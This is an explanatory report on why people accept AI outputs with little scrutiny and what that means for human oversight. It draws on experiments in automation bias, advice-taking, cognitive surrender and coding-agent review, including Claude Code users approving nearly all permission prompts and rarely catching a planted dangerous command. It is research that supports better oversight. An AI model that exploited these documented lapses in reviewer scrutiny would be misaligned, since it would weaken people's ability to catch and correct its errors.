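# Why people hand judgment to machines, and what that does to human oversight of AI

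## What it means to hand over judgment, and how scrutiny is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means checking an AI system's outputs or actions, and stopping or correcting them when they are wrong. A radiologist does this when reading a scan that a program has already marked up, and a lawyer does it when reviewing a brief that software helped to draft. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that many fields now treat it as perhaps the last safeguard against the harm such systems can do. Yet the people responsible for oversight often accept the machine's output with little checking. Researchers have proposed several reasons. People may believe that the machine judges better than they do, or they may want to save effort. They may hope to escape blame, feel less responsible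 for something a machine produced, or welcome relief from a hard choice. Some may no longer have the skill to check.

On April 9, 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy court containing citations that an AI tool had got wrong. Later that month a senior partner, Andrew Dietderich, apologized to the judge in a letter reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026). According to Dietderich, the firm's lawyers could use generative AI only after completing two training modules, where they were told to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual required them to check every citation independently. The firm also routinely reviewed all legal citations, whether or not they came from AI. That review missed the errors too, and another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed them out. Above the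 Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counted roughly 40 corrections, some of which Dietderich attributed to manual error.

Dietderich did not explain whether the reviewers skipped the check or did it and missed the errors, and the two look the same to an outsider. Scrutiny is the checking a person does before accepting an AI output, while approval is what that person records. A signature on a motion is evidence only of approval.

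### Advice, monitoring and delegation

People can hand over judgment to different degrees. Someone who takes an AI's advice still makes the decision. Experimenters usually study advice-taking with the judge-advisor system, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes in three steps: the participant makes a prediction, sees the AI's prediction, then makes a final decision.

In monitoring, the system does the work and the person watches, with nothing to do unless something goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues separate watching from intervening, and point out that to intervene, a person must understand enough to see that action is needed and have enough control to take it. Delegation goes further, because the person chooses only whether to hand over the decision, before knowing what it will be.

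Users of Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's machine, encounter all three. When the program proposes a plan, the user reads it and decides, much as with any advice. When it asks permission to run one command after another, the user has to monitor the requests and catch the rare bad one. A user who clicks "don't ask again" has delegated. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 62% of users had clicked that option for shell commands or used a mode that bypasses the permission checks.

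Findings about one of these situations may not hold for another. Someone who gives advice little weight may still be glad to delegate, because delegation changes who is accountable for the result. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, therefore treats advice-taking as a problem of information and delegation as a problem of accountability, in which people may shift blame.

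### Omission, commission and over-reliance

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that sorts the resulting errors into two types. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error by following a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it.

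*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured how participants responded to correct, incorrect and missing warnings from software that flags dangerous orders. Correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn of a dangerous order, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition with no warnings. The control was needed because people miss some errors even without the software. Participants also acted on false alarms, though less often than they overlooked unflagged problems. That difference was statistically significant in only one of the three conditions.

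The arrest of Angela Lipps looks like a commission error with more serious results. Police in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran a bank-fraud suspect's fake ID through facial recognition software, which returned Lipps's photograph as a possible match, and a detective in neighbouring Fargo requested a warrant. Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody (Ratanpal, MPR News, 2026). According to the lawsuit described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she went free after she and her attorney produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Fargo's police chief has apologized for mistakes in the investigation. The lawsuit's claim that the detective did not investigate properly is still an allegation, but evidence against the match seems to have been available. PPC Land's *AI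 facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest.

Over-reliance, in this report, means accepting a wrong AI output when the person could have found the error. Studies define it differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, counts any acceptance of incorrect AI advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, counts only cases in which people who were right switched to the AI's wrong answer. By that stricter definition, the teams over-relied 1.7% of the time, and the rate passed 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. Under-reliance was more common, with teams failing to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped.

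Neither way of counting is quite right for oversight. The broad one counts errors against people even when nobody in their position could have found them. The strict one leaves out anyone who never formed an answer of their own, including a reviewer who signs whatever arrives.

Alberdi (2009) objected that the term "over-reliance" implies people miss errors because they trust too much, when quite different mechanisms can be responsible. Managers who take the term at face value turn to training or new procedures, which address only some of those mechanisms. The objection is fair, and the safest course is to use the term for the outcome and leave the cause open.

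### Weight of advice

When the advice is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves someone. They use a ratio that *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists' work with AI, traces to Harvey and Fischer:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 15/20 = 0.75, so the person moved three quarters of the way toward the advice. A weight of 0 means they ignored it, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully.

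*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that the ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice and unstable when the two are close. For example, a person who moves from 59 to 62 after advice of 60 scores 3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, therefore excluded cases where the first estimate and the advice were less than five units apart, and capped the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1. Participants gave an average weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert.

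Two common terms in the literature are based on such comparisons. Algorithm appreciation means giving more weight to advice when it is said to come from an algorithm than when the same advice is said to come from a person. Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgment to an algorithm that performs as well or better.

*Stuck on Suggestions* gives 0.5 as a rough benchmark for the weight to put on well-meant advice that is independent of one's own estimate. If neither estimate leans high or low, and their errors are independent, the weight on the advice that minimizes the expected squared error is s² / (s² + a²), where s is the typical size of the person's error and a is that of the adviser's. Equal errors give 0.5. If the adviser's errors are half as large as the person's, the best weight is 0.8, and the person who moved from 40 to 55 was a little too cautious in giving the advice a weight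 of 0.75. If the adviser's errors are twice as large, the best weight is 0.2, and the same weight of 0.75 was rash.

Asking for a first estimate also affects the scrutiny being measured, because it makes people think before they see the machine's answer. This is a mild form of cognitive forcing, which means using interface features to make people think before or while they see that answer. Reviewers at work often start from the AI's draft, so scrutiny may well be higher in these experiments than in an office.

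### Why agreement with the AI proves little

For yes-or-no questions, researchers often use the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their own answer for the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the switch fraction, like the weight of advice, shows how much people rely on an AI but not whether they should have. Someone who agrees with an accurate system all day may be checking every item or none. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) compares the AI's advice with the answer the person would have given alone. Following the advice is harmful when it is worse than that answer and benign when the two are about equally good.

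Figures from Claude Code show why scrutiny is hard to measure. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that users click without thinking, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Perfect oversight would produce the same approval rate if 3% of the commands were harmful and users rejected only those.

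Testing whether people scrutinize outputs requires some that the experimenter knows to be wrong. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) caught it. This result is much better evidence of weak scrutiny than the 97% figure. Still, the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at stake, and people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most of the prompts with an automated check.

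Average accuracy can mislead in the same way as approval rates. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an October 2026 study in which researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute had 416 people judge an AI's answers. Participants scored 62.5% alone, 61.7% with one AI assistant and 64.5% with another, which looks like no effect. But the share of the AI's errors they caught fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with assistance. The averages hid this drop because participants judged the correct answers better with assistance.

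Asking people whether they checked is not enough either. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots who faced airline-type automation failures tended to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared.

### Four senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" has at least four meanings, and arguments about AI oversight often shift from one to another. It can mean that a person caused an outcome, had a duty to prevent it, is blamed for it by others, or feels responsible for it, whatever anyone else thinks.

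Dietderich's letter uses "responsibility" in two of these senses in one sentence. The firm's "responsibility to ensure the accuracy of all submissions" is a duty, and the partner then accepts blame with "I take responsibility for the failure to do so". As for who caused the errors, the legal journalist David Lat, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, supposed that a junior lawyer had done the research. Feeling responsible for the citations is the sense most likely to have affected how carefully reviewers checked them, but nobody outside the firm can know who, if anyone, felt that way.

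Psychologists have narrower terms for parts of this. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to someone who can reward or punish. It is related to blame, but it affects people before any blame is assigned. Felt responsibility is how much a person sees an outcome as their own doing. Sense of agency is the more basic experience of causing an outcome through one's own action.

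These do not always occur together. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm, and blame them when it occurs, but give them little power to prevent it. Holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more, but this finding came from a later analysis of the data and may only show that careful pilots feel accountable.

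Responsibility offloading means handing a decision to another agent in order to bear less blame or feel less responsible for the result. Because the motive defines it, a person who delegates to a machine because it is more accurate is not offloading responsibility, even if they are blamed less as a result.

### When does a reviewer check?

The proposed reasons for weak scrutiny fit into one inequality. It is this reference's own illustration and comes from no study. A reviewer checks an AI output when

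p · d · r · L > c + k

Here p is the chance that the AI is wrong, d the chance that checking finds the error, and L the loss if the error gets through. The reviewer expects to bear a share r of that loss, as punishment or guilt. On the other side, c is the effort of checking and k the discomfort of owning the decision. A reviewer who has checked the output has a view to stand by and can no longer say that the machine decided.

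Let p = 0.05, L = 1,000, c = 20 and k = 0. A skilled reviewer who bears the whole loss has d = 0.6 and r = 1, so the left side is 0.05 × 0.6 × 1 × 1,000 = 30. That exceeds 20, so the reviewer checks.

| Reviewer | d | r | Gain to the reviewer | Cost of checking | Checks? | Gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, bears the whole loss | 0.6 | 1 | 30 | 20 | Yes | 30 |
| Skilled, bears half the loss | 0.6 | 0.5 | 15 | 20 | No | 30 |
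| Half as skilled, bears the whole loss | 0.3 | 1 | 15 | 20 | No | 15 |

Halving the reviewer's share of the loss gives the same result, 15, as halving the reviewer's skill, and the reviewer skips the check in both cases. A manager who sees only the approvals therefore cannot tell whether the reviewer has lost responsibility or skill.

The two reviewers need different remedies, though. The skilled reviewer, who bears half the loss, skips a check that would gain 30 for everyone together and take 20 of effort. Bearing a larger share of the loss would lead that reviewer to check again. The less skilled reviewer already bears all of the loss, and a check by that person would gain only 15 for the same effort. Forcing that check would waste effort until training or better tools raised d or lowered c.

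A skilled reviewer may also skip the check for other reasons. If owning the decision adds 15 in discomfort, the right side rises to 35 and exceeds the 30 on the left. If the reviewer believes the AI errs 3% of the time instead of 5%, the left side falls to 18. People act on their beliefs about p and d, and they can be wrong about both. Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do or judge a task after a machine has been doing it, lowers the true d, but a reviewer who hasn't noticed the loss may keep checking and find less. This may have happened at Sullivan & Cromwell, or the reviewers there may not have looked.

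The model is crude. Nobody explicitly does this calculation, and it assumes that a reviewer who finds an error will correct it, although overriding a machine can carry its own risks. But the model makes the central question more precise. If p and c are held fixed when people stop scrutinizing AI outputs, how much of the change comes from the wish to shed responsibility (low r and high k), and how much from the loss of skill (low d)?

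## Believing that the machine judges better

A reviewer who thinks an AI is almost always right has little reason to check its work. In the inequality above, this belief lowers p, the reviewer's estimate of the chance of an error, and so lowers the gain from checking. This can happen even when the reviewer is neither lazy nor afraid of blame, and with current models the belief is often correct.

People follow any adviser more closely when they have reason to think the adviser is good. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. No other feature of the samples or tasks independently predicted how much weight people gave to advice.

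### The same advice with two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested whether people treat the word "algorithm" as a sign of quality. They gave everyone the same advice and changed only its stated source. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice that he weighed 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. The advice was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm that had averaged their guesses. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Their confidence in their own answers also rose about twice as much when the advice was attributed to an algorithm.

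The effect held for tasks that seem less suited to calculation. When people forecast the chart positions of pop songs, they gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.37 and a person's 0.21. When they predicted how much a stranger would like a possible date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. These gaps are nearly as large as the one between low- and high-quality advisers in the meta-analysis, though comparing separate studies this way is rough. The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the dating result, and on average they expected people to favour human advice.

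People who show algorithm appreciation can still give an algorithm's advice far too little weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people. The best weights would have been about 0.5 for the person's advice and close to 1 for the algorithm's. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34.

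The preference shrank when people's own judgment was the alternative. When participants chose whose forecast would determine their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Their confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both cases, but they trusted their own forecasts more than a stranger's. A reviewer who receives a finished AI draft has no answer of their own to prefer unless they redo the work.

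Expertise also affected how people used advice. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary online participants. The accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, and in one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to something that then happened. Still, experts who resist an algorithm may be ignoring its advice rather than scrutinizing it well.

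### After people see an algorithm err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people quickly turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well MBA students had done. Before the forecasts that counted, some participants saw how accurate a statistical model was on 15 students, some saw their own accuracy, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

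They would have earned $1.78 on average by choosing the model, against $1.38 by relying on themselves. Yet those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model beat the human, but as a group they were still among the least likely to choose it. In two of the studies, the human errors were about twice as large as the model's.

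People may lose confidence in a model after seeing its mistakes partly because they expected too much of it. In the largest study, participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. The control group expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right; it got 6 right. Participants who had seen it perform expected about 15. But participants also overestimated human forecasters, and seeing human mistakes reduced confidence in the human in only one of four studies, compared with all four for the model.

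The two sets of experiments are compatible. Participants in the *Algorithm appreciation* studies never learned how accurate the advice was. The control groups of Dietvorst and colleagues had not seen the model err either, and they preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. People seem to start with a high opinion of algorithms and lower it sharply when they see a failure.

Reviewers mostly discover errors by checking. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, recalled that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify more. A reviewer who has stopped checking will find fewer such errors, so an inflated belief in the system's accuracy can probably last a long time.

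### Capability and personalization

In the meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to work out when people prefer AI and when they avoid it. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and think the task needs no personalization, meaning attention to someone's particular circumstances. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and otherwise favoured humans by 0.50.

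The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate figures for the four combinations, excluding eight outliers. Positive numbers mean a preference for AI.

| | Personalization unnecessary | Personalization necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI not seen as more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People therefore seem to prefer a machine only if they believe it is better, but that belief isn't enough on its own. The evidence is indirect because, as MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* explains, coders rather than the original participants rated how capable AI seemed in each context. The results also vary widely. Even in the top left cell, the 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.14 to 0.67, which includes some aversion.

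Appreciation was also stronger for physical robots than for software, in countries with low unemployment, and in experiments where each participant saw only one source. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. Most important for oversight, appreciation was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour, so people may follow an AI less than their praise for it suggests.

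The studies listed in the supplement all date from 2022 or earlier, so they mostly concern systems much weaker than today's. If the theory is right, more and more tasks should move from the bottom row of the table to the top as models improve. For impersonal tasks, people would then shift from aversion to appreciation.

People who check AI outputs often see the work as impersonal. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who regards screening résumés as impersonal and thinks AI does it better, while applicants see it as very personal. The applicants would want a human to look closely, but the recruiter, who is able to do so, would see little need.

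### Judging advice and having to act on it

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes another meta-analysis, which separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must accept or reject it. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI content. For example, people rated health plans from an AI as highly as plans from a human when they did not have to act, but were more likely to adopt the human's plan. The preference for humans weakened when the decision felt psychologically distant, for instance because it had little personal relevance.

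This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that people's attitudes toward AI are more favourable than their behaviour. It seems to conflict with the results on algorithm appreciation, since those participants had to give an answer, often with money at stake, and still gave more weight to the algorithm. Psychological distance probably explains much of the difference, because a stranger's weight and next week's pop chart matter little to participants. The human advisers in those experiments were also anonymous fellow participants, while someone choosing a health plan may be comparing the AI with a trained professional.

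Reviewers fall between the two groups. They have to decide, but the consequences usually fall on an applicant, a patient or a client. If distance affects reviewers as it does consumers, they should be more willing to accept an AI's output than the people it affects would be. This is an extrapolation, and a reviewer who expects to be blamed for an error may not feel distant.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, also found a gap between opinion and action. Participants decided how to donate money after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, yet donation decisions did not differ across the three conditions. Since neither adviser had a detectable effect, the experiment cannot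 show which one people would follow when advice does change their decisions, but it does show that high trustworthiness ratings are poor evidence of deference.

### When deference is reasonable

Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority when it has expertise that gives others reason to rely on it. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), one test is whether a rational person would judge that the source can reach a more accurate conclusion than they could alone. A calculator passes this test for arithmetic, and current AI models pass it for many people on many tasks. The paper adds that the user should adequately understand what the technology can and cannot do. This is harder with a general-purpose model than with a calculator, because the model may be excellent at one task and unreliable at another that looks similar.

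People can also defer too little. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis of over 100 experimental studies, found that humans and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI is the better of the two, a person who keeps adjusting its answers may well make them worse.

But a reviewer can accept that the AI is more accurate and still have good reason to check its answers. Suppose an AI answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a reviewer working alone answers 80 correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 23 questions. The AI will be right on 19 of those and the reviewer on 4, so a reviewer who can only choose between the two answers should choose the AI's every time. But those 23 disagreements include four of the AI's five errors, so a reviewer who investigates each one before choosing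 an answer could find most of the AI's errors.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) compares two ways of deferring to an authority. Under preemptionism, the authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons. Under the total evidence account, which the paper defends, the verdict is added to those reasons and may outweigh them. A reviewer who followed preemptionism would set their own view aside and never notice when it differed from the machine's. The paper argues that this is especially risky with AI, which is opaque and gives few signs when it has failed.

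A reviewer's belief about an AI's accuracy can also be correct on average but wrong about the case at hand. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs. With the earlier values for a skilled reviewer who bears the whole loss, checking one output gains 0.01 × 0.6 × 1 × 1,000 = 6 and costs 20, so the reviewer sensibly skips it. But if 8 of the 10 errors occur among 50 unusual outputs, the error rate among those outputs is 16%, and checking one of them gains 96. A reviewer who relies on the overall error rate will skip these checks too and miss 8 errors that were worth looking for.

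Greater accuracy can make the remaining errors harder to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so d may fall along with p. It also cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. The inequality gives a simple version of this result, since if p halves, the reviewer's share of the loss must double to keep the incentive to check unchanged. Total harm can increase even when the error rate falls. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

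### What belief in accuracy cannot explain

People do not always choose the source they think is more accurate. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human chose to bet on the human. Seeing the model err made participants less likely to choose it, even if they still expected it to make perfect predictions more often than they would. *In Praise of Computation* found that when people had to choose between an algorithm and a human, information about the algorithm persuaded many of them to choose it but did not sway many others.

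People also care about control. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) describe three experiments with 841 people on financial and romantic decisions. They found little sign that people are averse to algorithms by default. Participants weighed better outcomes against how much control they would keep, and the balance depended on the kind of decision.

These results concern people who are reluctant to rely on a machine, whereas weak oversight often involves people who accept its outputs despite reasons for doubt. Sullivan & Cromwell had told its lawyers to trust nothing that AI produced, and false citations still reached the court. Some of the lawyers may have trusted the tool anyway, but even those who distrusted it might not have checked its output. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available and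 their interest in the task, as well as to their confidence in the AI. People can also want to delegate first, and then come to believe the machine is accurate as a way of justifying that wish.

Experiments can test whether reviewers skip checks only because they think the AI is accurate. Making reviewers answerable for the AI's errors does not change how often it is wrong. If belief in its accuracy were their only reason for skipping checks, this change should not affect how closely they check its work, unless it also led them to reconsider how accurate the AI is.

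## Saving attention and effort

Reviewers who doubt an AI may still skip a check because it takes time and attention, which the inequality above represents as c. This term includes the value of whatever else the reviewer could have done with the time, so it is higher for a busy reviewer than for an idle one doing the same check.

Automation bias can be a way of saving attention. Suppose a pilot has to keep an aircraft on course while watching a row of gauges. Without an alarm, the pilot must look away from the course every few seconds to check the gauges, and nearly always finds nothing wrong. If an alarm usually sounds when a gauge shows a problem, most of these checks are unnecessary, so the pilot stops making them and waits for the alarm. The pilot then misses a problem when the alarm fails to sound, which is an omission error. If the alarm sounds when nothing is wrong, the pilot may act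 on it without checking the gauge, which is a commission error. Researchers use the term "complacency" for a drop in monitoring that follows a run of reliable performance.

### An aid that raised scores and caused errors

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared people who had such an alarm with people who did not. Eighty undergraduates ran a simplified flight simulator for eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press buttons when their aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. Skitka told them that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and the map were always right.

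The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. People who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while people without it missed 0.18. Both groups had the same gauges and map, so the aid must have changed how closely people watched them. The aid displayed a wrong directive on six other events, and people followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, although the correct reading was on the screen. Only one person followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

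The aid still helped overall. People who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for people without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about 6 fewer on the other 12. Relying on the aid was worthwhile as long as a mistake on one of those 12 events was less than about 1.8 times as bad as a mistake on one of the 88. The students in the study were earning course credit and had no reason to treat either kind of mistake as worse, but a pilot might.

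Participants underestimated the aid's reliability, so too much faith in it does not explain these errors. On average, they thought that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. There is also little evidence that the aid saved them attention. Compared with people without the aid, those who had it rated the task as equally difficult, reported as much effort, and kept the symbol on the target no better. They may have relaxed slightly in a way that the questionnaire did not pick up.

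Skitka also found that, among 39 people with the aid, those who believed it helped them respond accurately made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.59). So did those who agreed that it had let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks (0.44 and 0.66).

The second pair of correlations is weak evidence that shedding responsibility weakens scrutiny. Participants answered the questions after the trials, so those who had leaned on the aid may have been describing what they did. Responsibility for a gauge probably also meant the job of watching it rather than blame for missing something, so someone who handed over that job purely to save attention would have agreed just as readily. With only 39 people, a correlation of 0.44 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.66, so the data cannot show whether offloading mattered more than belief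 in the aid. Experiments that manipulate accountability are a better test.

The report is also inconsistent about perceived reliability. According to its text, the people who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. In its table, however, people who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.44. The table is probably right. The questions asked how often the aid failed, and the answers seem to have been misread in the text as ratings of reliability. The table's result is also more plausible, since people who expect failures have more reason to look at the gauges.

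### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied people who could consult a chatbot while solving puzzles. They define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps thinking about the whole.

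The three experiments had 1,372 participants. Each person was given seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind and the right one takes some thought. Most participants could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

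In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with one solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with a chatbot were also more confident (77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3), and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

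The 79.8% figure makes the chatbot's influence look larger than it was. The planted errors were ones people tend to make by themselves, so someone who had already reached the wrong answer before seeing the chatbot give it would count as having followed the chatbot. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, though it includes puzzles on which participants didn't open the chat. If the chatbot mattered only when people consulted it, a wrong answer lowered their chance of solving the puzzle by about 27 percentage points, which is still a large effect.

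Saving effort seems to be only part of the reason. People who enjoy effortful thinking used the chat less and did better on the puzzles with planted errors. But among people who opened the chat, they were not reliably less likely to follow a wrong answer, while those with more trust in AI were much more likely to do so. In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. If people relied on the chatbot mainly to save time, the limit should have made them rely on it more. Instead they consulted it slightly less often (50% of the time against 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% against 75%). But consulting a chatbot also takes time, so this is a rough test.

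The third experiment added a payment of $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told people after each puzzle whether they had been right. The share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only in combination, so their effects can't be separated. Payment raises the reviewer's own loss from an error, while feedback shows the reviewer that the chatbot makes mistakes and so raises their estimate of p.

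| Puzzles solved | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot gives the right answer | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot gives a wrong answer | 30.7% | 45.5% |

With payment and feedback, people scored higher in every row, and improved most when they had no chatbot, so they seem to have worked harder on everything. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer, people scored 12 points below their unaided score without payment and feedback, and 19 points below it with them. Each person solved only one puzzle unaided, so the difference between those gaps may be noise. But nothing in the table suggests that payment and feedback made a faulty chatbot less harmful compared with having none.

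### A model that was usually wrong

Following AI advice usually helps, which makes it hard to tell sensible delegation from a failure to think. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, addressed this problem by using advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got the study's questions wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

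In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask for its advice. Across the conditions with no money at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

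Saving effort cannot by itself explain why people copied the AI's answers, because leaving the box blank was easier than asking the AI and counted as declining. They seem to have copied the answers mostly because they believed them. Effort may explain why people didn't look for a second source, although Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone did.

Results from participants with money at stake support this reading. They gained $0.10 for each correct answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one, so it paid to answer only if they were more than 50% sure. With AI, their average confidence was 73.5, and they declined just 2% of the questions. Answering was reasonable given their confidence, but they were right only 17% of the time. On these averages, they lost about 6 cents a question, compared with about 1 cent for people without AI. In a later experiment that showed a reminder of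 the stakes with every question, people with AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, and asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the results, because the tool was not reliable. But participants could only have known that by recognizing its errors. Several leading models, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest question right, so it was not foolish to expect good advice from an AI. People rarely noticed bad advice in the experiments, but that does not show they would have been wrong to trust a typical model.

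In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically. Without money at stake, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, much as before. People therefore don't have to choose to consult an AI for its answer to affect them, which matters for AI summaries in search engines and for drafts that arrive in a reviewer's queue.

### Programmers who checked and still missed the defect

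The people in these experiments answered trivia questions and worked on puzzles, and nobody had asked them to oversee anything. *Looks Fine to Me*, cited earlier for its interviews with AI users, also includes an experiment on oversight in programming. In it, 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent, a program that writes and edits code by itself. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others it failed an automated check, and a comment explained the problem. On the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the check did not catch. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

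The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. On 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

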